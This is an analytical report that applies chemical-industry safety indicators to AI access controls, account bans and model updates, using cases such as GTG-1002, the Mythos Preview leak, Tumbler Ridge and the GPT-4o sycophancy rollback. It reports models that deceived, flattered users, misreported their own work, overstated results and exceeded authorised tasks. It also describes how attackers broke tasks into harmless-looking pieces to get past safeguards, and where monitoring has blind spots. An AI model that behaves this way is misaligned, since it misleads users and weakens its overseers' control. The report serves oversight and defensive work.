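Anthropic runs two schemes: the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers, developed with the US government, and the Cyber Verification Program for "qualifying security professionals", according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The cyber scheme had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three tiers. Anthropic accepts applications from customers on paid plans or linked cloud accounts, but not from free users. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Vetted organisations can use the next version from November through the same two schemes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

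Anthropic described its vetting in 2025, when it began exempting some customers from its biological-weapons classifiers. Its staff checked by hand whether each organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and kept its information secure. The company also monitored how exempt customers used the model and looked for leaked API keys, which software uses like passwords to access the model.

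One successful applicant to the cyber scheme has posted Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic lifts its default blocks on "dual-use" work, such as penetration testing (a trial break-in that the target's owner has agreed to), for one organisation's account and only for the uses in its application. A second account at the same firm needs its own application. Ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control systems, which attackers use to direct machines they have broken into, stay off limits to everyone in the scheme. Anthropic says it will keep monitoring the account and may revoke or narrow the approval if activity falls outside the approved uses.

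Access can also end for reasons unrelated to a user's conduct. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable, then restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls.

Monitoring depends on stored conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. The company therefore keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems search them for harmful content. Anthropic once required every member of the cyber scheme to allow this storage, but eligible members who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can now keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. The replacement keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer does any human review.

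### The permit to work

The permit-to-work system on HSE's storage site covers high-risk maintenance, such as welding near flammable liquids. The desired outcome is that the work causes no damage or injury. A permit sets out the hazards and precautions, and someone with authority approves it before the work starts. It lasts for a limited time, and the crew must show that they have finished the job properly.

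HSE's one lagging indicator for this control is the number of incidents in which poorly controlled maintenance could have damaged the plant. Its two leading indicators are the share of permits that specify the hazards and precautions adequately, and the share of work that follows the permit's conditions. HSE expects companies to measure both on a sample, and considers compliance with the conditions the most important thing to know. It drops two other candidates because defining which activities need a permit is a one-off task that is unlikely to deteriorate, and recording a time limit matters less than authorising the work before it starts.

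Anthropic's approval is structured much like a permit. It names one organisation and a set of permitted uses, so staff can identify breaches and count the ones they find. The main difference is that a permit ends with the job it covers, whereas Anthropic's approval email has no expiry date and the user never has to report that the work is finished. HSE could leave time limits unmeasured, but they probably matter more with a standing approval, because employees leave, firms change owners and the work drifts away from what the application described.

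### An invented example

Suppose a developer lets 40 security firms use a cyber model with reduced safeguards, and the firms hold 100,000 conversations with it each month. The firms and all the figures are invented. Following HSE's steps, the developer might choose these indicators.

| | HSE's permit to work | Invented access tier |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | High-risk maintenance causes no damage or injury | Only approved firms use the model, and only for the defensive work they described |
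| Leading indicator for approvals | Share of permits with adequate hazards and precautions | Share of quarterly access reviews done on schedule |
| Tolerance | Set by management | No review overdue |
| Leading indicator for use | Share of work that follows the permit's conditions | Share of 200 sampled conversations a month that fall within the approved purpose |
| Tolerance | Set by management | 99 per cent |
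| Lagging indicator | Incidents in which the plant could have suffered damage | Unauthorised uses found |

In an access review, staff check that each firm still qualifies, that the people with access still work there and that its stated purpose still holds. HSE rejects punctuality as a measure of maintenance inspections but accepts it for alarm tests. Punctuality is a useful measure for access reviews because reviewing on time limits how long an out-of-date approval can last. The developer should also record how many reviews lead it to change or cancel an approval, to help identify reviewers who renew everything.

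Suppose that in one month every review is on time, all 200 sampled conversations fit their purpose and nobody finds an unauthorised use. The sample rules out widespread abuse but not a small amount. If 1.5 per cent of the month's conversations, or 1,500, were outside their purpose, a random sample of 200 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. One determined attacker would need far fewer than 1,500.

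### Three ways to pass every check

A thief who steals a firm's API key gets the access approved for that firm. An access review would find nothing wrong, because the firm still qualifies and the key belongs to it. Sampling may not help either, because an approved tester and a thief can ask for the same exploit. The difference is whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the attack, and the developer doesn't see the contract that records this. An inspector on a tank farm can go to the job and compare the work with the permit, but an AI developer can't make an equivalent check, however much it samples. Asking firms to register their targets in advance would make the control more like a real permit, but would somewhat reduce their clients' confidentiality.

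An approved user's purpose can also change. A firm that applied to do bug-bounty work might start probing a competitor, or one employee might do so without the firm's knowledge. The stated conditions help because they make the change a breach even if the model would allow every individual request. But reviewers who read single conversations will often miss it. It would be better to sample a month of one account's activity, which requires the developer to store the conversations or have the customer do it.

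Restricted access also depends on safeguards in the partner's environment. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when automated monitoring detects a worrying pattern, the signal goes directly to the customer for review. This should make stolen credentials easier to catch, since a firm knows better than Anthropic who was at work on a given night. The review is a much weaker safeguard if the firm, or the person who reads the alerts, now wants to use the model for something other than the approved purpose. Unlike a contractor with a welding permit, who works on the site operator's premises, an approved AI customer works on its own premises. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to document how safeguards hold up in partners' environments, and the company keeps that documentation confidential.

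The lagging indicator has the same three blind spots, because it counts only the uses that someone has found. It also depends on how many organisations have access. Anthropic first gave access to its Mythos models to more than 40 organisations, and later added about 150. If each organisation had a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its access in a given year (another invented figure), the expected number of leaks would rise from about 0.8 to 3.8 a year, even if the quality of vetting stayed the same. A developer should therefore track leaks per organisation as well as the total.

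### The Mythos Preview leak

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave that first group access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. Unauthorized users gained access the same day. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, and the other press accounts relay its reporting. The unauthorized users belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used this person's access and guessed the model's location, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web, they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had formatted others.

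The leak seems to have come to light because the intruders disclosed it. According to Tech Brew (2026), the group told Bloomberg when it had gained access and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The phrase "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the leak from outside. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared, so if Anthropic knew earlier, it had not managed to shut the group out.

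The invented indicators would have done poorly. A quarterly access review might not have fallen within those two weeks, and if it had, staff would have found an approved supplier and a contractor who really worked there. Anthropic's search for leaked keys on black markets would probably also have missed the group, because nobody needed to sell a key.

Sampling conversations had a better chance of catching the group. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Such use should have looked odd to a reviewer, since the programme was for defensive security work. If the supplier accounted for 1 per cent of all conversations and the intruders for a tenth of the supplier's, a random sample of 200 would have included at least one of the intruders' conversations 18 per cent of the time. Taking five conversations from each of 40 organisations, including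 the supplier, would have raised the chance to 41 per cent with the same total. Both figures assume that the developer could read conversations from the supplier's environment. The intruders would also have stood out only because their use was harmless, whereas someone planning an attack would have asked for the kind of help that approved users ask for.

The lagging indicator would have shown zero for two weeks, then one on the day a news organisation published the story. From then on, HSE's method works as intended. Although nobody had reported any damage, the event counts as a failure under HSE's definition and requires an investigation. If the leading indicators were on target, HSE's review rule would point to an ineffective control, which seems right. The approvals may all have been in order, but keeping outsiders away from the model depended on other controls. To check those, the developer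 needed something closer to HSE's tests of shutdown systems, such as regular attempts to reach the model from a supplier's account that has no approval.

One leak is weak evidence of how often restricted access fails, and this one involved a preview model in its first days. But it shows that a leak can go unreported until someone chooses to reveal it. This group collected news of unreleased models and was willing to demonstrate its access to a journalist, whereas a criminal group would have kept quiet.

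### Access without a conversation

Dual assurance suits the part of this control that the developer administers, because approvals are discrete and carry written conditions, and staff can check whether reviews are on time and whether each active account is on the approved list. Dual assurance is less suited to open-ended use by approved customers, because telling legitimate use from abuse often requires facts that are not in the conversation. It fails for intruders who avoid notice, because every indicator in the example depends on someone recognising them.

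Anthropic has begun to offer narrower access that would be easier to measure. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, where it runs in the background on a defined task. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask for an exploit. Each product has a short list of permitted outputs, so software could check every output instead of a sample, and any output not on the list would be a breach, whoever was logged in. However, the supplier that builds the product still has direct access to the model, and the group that reached Mythos Preview got in through a supplier.

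## Account monitoring and bans

Narrow products suit security firms with one defined task, but most people use a general chatbot or connect their own software to the model. Classifiers block some of these users' harmful requests, but they check one exchange at a time. Operators therefore also monitor accounts for abuse that shows only over many exchanges, and they ban accounts that break the rules. Operators record each ban, so the number of bans is easy to collect and tempting to use as a lagging indicator.

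### From a flag to a ban

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors and bans ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI flags possible abuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the case, send it for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, close the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

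Anthropic's process is similar. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists warnings and suspensions as alternatives to closing an account. For services covered by European Union rules, the company also takes reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

OpenAI decides separately whether to tell the police. It investigates a small share of cases more deeply, with staff rating the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the criteria allow for users who never mention a target, weapon or date.

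Both companies publish threat reports on some of the abusers they have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. The same report covers accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers more than 30 groups that the company tracks by number. These reports help show how abuse works, but they can't show how often it happens, because the companies choose the cases from only the abusers they found.

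### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state, using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests, and split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

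Anthropic does not say how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed, only that the cover story hid the group long enough to launch it and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The investigation took another ten days. Staff banned accounts as they identified them, so some may have stayed open for part of that time.

The missing figure is the time from first misuse to ban, which a manager would want to know more than almost anything else about this control because the attacks were fast. In Anthropic's worked examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. At that speed, an attacker whose account goes unnoticed for one day can do serious damage.

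Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic alone, including the detection date, the link to China, the numbers of targets and successes, and the share of the work that Claude did. The published account doesn't identify the targets or include internet addresses or code samples that outsiders could check against their own logs. Anthropic had little reason to invent intrusions that its own product carried out, though the story is also good publicity for the product's abilities. The company says it can see only what the group did with Claude. Even those records needed checking, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

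Each confirmed intrusion is a lagging event under HSE's definition. Anthropic responded much as HSE would want, by improving its classifiers and starting work on earlier detection of automated attacks. But closing the accounts did not necessarily end the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some of the victims' networks, and those teams could continue without Claude.

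### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 automated systems detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) adds that OpenAI keeps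 a high threshold for referrals because an unannounced police visit can distress people and referrals raise privacy concerns. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), the attacker began using the second account soon after the ban and used ChatGPT until February 2026. Over the last six months she also exchanged daily Discord messages with someone in the United States whom prosecutors have since charged with conspiracy to commit murder. That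 person has pleaded not guilty.

Other parts of the story are less certain. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine's September article on the second account did not describe its sources. The magazine's reporter later told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history. OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, and the company denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid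 to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, so independent evidence may settle some of these questions.

### Whether the ban worked

Whether the ban worked depends on the control's aim, which HSE tells companies to define before they choose indicators. If the aim is to stop people using ChatGPT to further violence, the June ban achieved this for one account, but the same person soon returned to the service. The control therefore failed even by this narrow standard, and the failure lasted until the attack. A count of bans would have recorded one success in June and no failure afterwards.

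A broader outcome would be that what the operator learns about a dangerous user helps prevent violence. A ban does little to achieve this, because it removes the person from the operator's view without alerting anyone else. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI also has good reason not to report everyone who writes about violence, since it has hundreds of millions of users and few of the people who write about violence will hurt anyone.

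O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its referral criteria "several months ago", and that it would report the June account if it discovered the account today. If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have rechecked old bans and referred this case to the police before the shooting. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI rechecked them. The share of past bans for violence that staff recheck after each change of criteria would make a good leading indicator, because the list of cases already exists.

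An operator's indicators can reasonably cover only its own controls, as a chemical site's indicators cover its own tanks. By that standard, OpenAI's ban would have worked if the Tumbler Ridge attacker had planned everything on another company's service, though the public might have been no safer. Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned the attacker, and neither ban applied beyond the company that imposed it. Reuters reports that several of the accounts OpenAI banned for fraud had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, which their users presumably still have. An operator could count a ban as a success for its own service and investigate any later harm it hears about. But harm elsewhere will seldom pass HSE's test of whether the company would know when it had happened. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI connected the banned account to the attacker after the attacker's name was public.

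### Why a ban count is a poor lagging indicator

A lagging indicator counts failures, which for account monitoring are the abusive accounts that stay open. A ban is more like an alarm that worked. Suppose a service has 10,000 abusive accounts and detects 20 per cent of them, so it bans 2,000 and misses 8,000. A year later it has 8,000 abusive accounts and detects 40 per cent, so it bans 3,200 and misses 4,800. A manager who treats bans as failures would see a 60 per cent rise and conclude that the control was getting worse, although undetected accounts had fallen by 40 per cent.

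Treating bans as successes is no safer. If abusive accounts had tripled to 30,000 and the detection rate had halved to 10 per cent, the service would have banned 3,000 accounts, also more than in the first year, but missed 27,000. If *A* accounts are abusive and the operator detects a share *d* of them, it bans *B* = *Ad* accounts and misses *B*(1 − *d*)/*d*. Without *d*, a ban total is compatible with almost any amount of undetected abuse.

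Measuring *d* takes a lot of work. If 8,000 undetected abusers are scattered among 10 million accounts, reviewers would have to read about 125,000 randomly chosen accounts to find 100 of them, and would have to recognise abuse as well disguised as GTG-1002's. The operator can also plant test accounts and count how many its systems catch, but these accounts will resemble only the kinds of abuse its staff have thought of.

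Anthropic's published totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. The series begins with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and Anthropic has since added new figures every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
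| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last six months of the series. More customers, more abuse, better detection and stricter rules could each account for some of the rise, but Anthropic publishes no breakdown. In 2025 the company's description of what leads to a ban mentioned only its usage policy. It now also lists its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. That change came before the rise, so it cannot be the only cause.

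The number of bans also makes HSE's method impractical. HSE expects failures to be rare enough for a company to investigate each one and learn from it. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes per ban, reviewing them all would take some 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts, and the GTG-1002 investigation alone took ten days. An operator has to choose which cases to investigate, so it needs a rule for judging their severity before it needs a count of them.

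The total also counts accounts rather than people. A spammer who loses 500 accounts adds 500 bans, while someone who loses one account and keeps using a second adds one. Like the number of reported jailbreaks, the total mixes trivial events with serious ones.

Some bans are mistakes. If the service in the example also has 10 million legitimate accounts and wrongly bans one in 10,000, that adds 1,000 bans to the 3,200 correct ones, so nearly a quarter of all bans are mistakes. An operator that raises its detection rate by flagging more readily will probably increase both correct and mistaken bans, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each.

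A better lagging indicator would count only accounts that did serious harm before the operator closed them, and record how many days each was active. GTG-1002 would appear as one operation and a handful of intrusions. The indicator would still miss abusers whom nobody catches, but the events would be few enough for the operator to investigate each one and learn what the monitoring overlooked.

### Measuring the work itself

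The method works better with leading indicators, because much of enforcement is office work that leaves records. Staff receive a flag, read it, make a decision and answer any appeal. The operator can measure how long each step takes and how often a second reviewer disagrees.

The share of appeals that succeed would be a useful indicator. It stayed between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent for three half-years, including 3.3 per cent in late 2025, a figure that No AI Lockout, a campaign by users who have lost access, also calculates from Anthropic's data. It then jumped to 10.6 per cent, so a tolerance of 5 per cent would have forced an investigation in 2026. The cause might be a new detector that flags more legitimate users, or more generous reviewers, which would be less worrying. Managers could find out by rereading a sample of the reversed cases, but no sample of bans would show how many abusers went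 undetected.

Appeals also give an incomplete count of wrongful bans, since only about 3.5 per cent of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period led to an appeal. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4 per cent of all bans. If accounts that never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those that did, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Checking a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed would narrow the range. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes reports of whole companies losing access.

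Review times are at least as important, particularly for attacks that take hours. An operator might require its staff to decide 95 per cent of the most serious flags within an hour. Reviewers could meet that target by banning every flagged account, so the operator should also check the reversal rate. Neither Anthropic's Transparency Hub nor OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives review times. OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately once it decides on a ban, but that aim doesn't cover how long a flag waits for a reviewer.

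The return of banned users is harder to measure. An operator could track the share who open a new account within 90 days and how long each new account stays open. But it can count only the returns it recognises, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI recognised the return about eight months late. A low repeat rate could mean that banned users have given up or that the matching system is poor. Staff can find out which is true by trying to return after a ban, using real offenders' methods. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence, but gave no interval or target.

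OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police. It does report government requests for data, and the 126,597 child-safety reports OpenAI sent in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. After Tumbler Ridge the company promised to work with Canada on transparency about its police referrals, so a count of them would be an obvious addition. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies to publish enforcement data, in periodic reports on content moderation, complaints and the use of automated tools, as OpenAI acknowledges.

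Child-safety reporting is also the part of enforcement that most resembles a chemical plant. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching. A file either matches a known image or it doesn't, so engineers can test the matching system as they would test a high-level alarm. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and the operator again cannot know how many the classifier missed.

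## Changing a model that is already in use

Most measurements of a deployed system depend on the model, and developers now replace or retrain their models every few weeks. Hash matching is an exception, because it gives the same result whichever model the user is talking to. The chemical industry treats change as a hazard in its own right. At Grangemouth, for example, pipework failed after past modifications had left it with too little support.

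### How HSE measures change

On HSE's storage site, the plant-change control covers any new specification for a hose, coupling, pump, pipe or tank. The desired outcome is that the equipment works as well after the change as before it. HSE chooses one lagging indicator, the number of times equipment falls below the desired standard because of a deficient change. It prefers this broader count to counting only the leaks and fires that followed changes, because the broader count already includes them.

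One leading indicator is the share of changes authorised before the work began. HSE chose it because approvals granted afterwards show where people made dangerous changes in a hurry.

HSE words the other leading indicator, on risk assessment, in two ways. Its summary table uses the share of changes that had an adequate risk assessment beforehand. Its page on plant change uses the share of HAZOP actions that staff have completed. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team works through a design, asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour, and sets an action for each problem it finds. The first version measures whether staff assessed the risks adequately, and the second measures whether they dealt with the problems the assessment found.

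HSE also considered an indicator for checks of the plant after each change. It calls these checks important and fairly easy to record, and dropped the indicator only to limit the total number of indicators.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. GPT-4o was its default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how staff make such an update. They train a base model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

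The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI then ran the combined model through test sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

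Nobody had told these testers to look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

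OpenAI's test results were good, but a few experts were uneasy. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Users were reporting that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

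In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had made the model more sycophantic only in combination. The new feedback signal probably favoured agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A chemical company that assesses each modification separately could miss the same kind of interaction.

### What HSE's indicators would have recorded

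Somebody at OpenAI authorised the launch in advance, and staff assessed the model before release, so both leading indicators would have read 100 per cent. The lagging indicator would have recorded a failure, because the model fell below a standard that OpenAI had already written down. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

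Under HSE's review rule, this combination means that staff operate the control correctly but it does not work. That was true here. Telling staff to follow the procedure more carefully would have achieved nothing, because it had no step that could have stopped the launch. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and changed the procedure. It added tests for sycophancy and made behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

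However, the method deserves only modest credit. Users had made the problem obvious by the time the lagging indicator recorded anything. The leading indicator gave no warning, because staff could have filled it in correctly only after the failure. HSE's summary table requires an "adequate" assessment, so this indicator should arguably have been below target all along, but OpenAI believed the assessment was adequate until the launch showed otherwise.

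The HAZOP version would have done better if a tester's unease had counted as an open action. OpenAI would then have had to investigate it or launch with the action still on record as open. The percentage would have been below target on 24 April, when a manager could still have acted on it. This requires a rule that an expert's doubt goes on the list even when nobody can say what is wrong.

OpenAI noticed the fault quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and users publicised it, which was partly luck. Users in the A/B test had liked the same model, and someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to press thumbs-down. If OpenAI had introduced the same shift gradually over several updates, each step might have gone unnoticed.

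### One change without approval and one that OpenAI stopped

At 3:15 on the morning of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. Grok then made statements about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks on employees who edit them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

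HSE's authorisation indicator exists for this sort of event. But HSE had in mind a crew that makes a hurried change and gets the signature later, so the change eventually reaches the records. Someone who avoids review altogether may leave no entry in the change log, and a percentage calculated from that log would still be 100. To catch this, the developer has to compare the running system with the last approved version. This is easier for software than for a plant, because a program can compare two prompts every minute and treat any difference as an unauthorised change.

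The indicator would also have shown a repeat. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025. A second failure within three months suggests that the company's response to the first was too weak. The outside evidence is thin, since the claim that nobody had approved the change comes only from xAI. HSE's lagging indicator depends on linking each fault to a change, but according to The Decoder, xAI had not publicly clarified whether the May change also explained Grok's remarks questioning the death toll of the Holocaust.

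OpenAI's emergency fix to GPT-4o was a new system prompt, introduced late on a Sunday night. HSE counts retrospective approvals because staff make changes like this quickly and under pressure. In its account, OpenAI does not say who approved the prompt or what staff tested beforehand. Speed was probably right, because waiting would have left a faulty model in place for another day. But an urgent fix can have side effects, so an operator should record it as a change and assess it afterwards.

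In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. It improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up on difficult tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that press reports did not identify them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell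 short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

The company had promised this after GPT-4o, when it made deception a reason to block a launch. The refusal may also have been a response to pressure that summer, when OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems and the company had paused some training. One refusal is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

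HSE's plant-change indicators would not have counted the refusal, because they cover only changes that a company goes ahead with. A developer could add a count of the releases that its review stopped or sent back. A long run of zeros would suggest that the review was a formality. A rising count would be ambiguous, like a rising number of bans, because it could result from stricter reviewers or worse models.

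OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they were initially easier to jailbreak. OpenAI made both models stricter about high-risk requests. It is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

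Whether HSE's lagging indicator should count these regressions depends on the standard a new model must meet. If it must be at least as good as the old model in every respect, GPT-6.2 Astra was below standard on the day of its release. If it must only meet a fixed minimum, it may have passed. A replacement pump either meets its specification or doesn't, but a new model is usually better at some things and worse at others, and Jain describes safety decisions as trade-offs. Management would need to decide how much each safety result may fall before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise, they will tend to set the standard to fit the model that is ready to ship.

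### When the baseline changes with the model

Anthropic released three models in 60 days: Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By November OpenAI was comparing its new releases with Claude Fable 5.2, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI took 75 days to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Travers and colleagues advise updating the indicators after any modification, which at this pace would mean starting again every few weeks.

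The indicators on other controls also need to start again. This can be true of a misuse classifier's indicator even when nobody changes the classifier. Suppose users send a model 10,000 disguised harmful requests. The model refuses 90 per cent of them, and the classifier blocks 98 per cent of the 1,000 answers that remain, so 20 get through. A new model refuses only 80 per cent. The classifier still blocks 98 per cent, so its indicator stays the same, but 40 harmful answers now get through. The number of blocked answers also doubles, from 980 to 1,960, which a manager could mistake for better protection.

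The hazard can also grow. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response, but eleven weeks later the risk had risen again. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs developers a quarter as much, succeeded in 50.5 per cent.

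Making a deployed model more capable without revising its safety targets would be like refilling a storage site's lubricating-oil tanks with something explosive while keeping the old inspection targets. If managers had decided that one overdue access review in a hundred was tolerable, they made that decision for a model that would have been less useful to a thief. The same applies to the time an operator allows reviewers to examine a flagged account. The percentages might stay the same even though the risk had risen.

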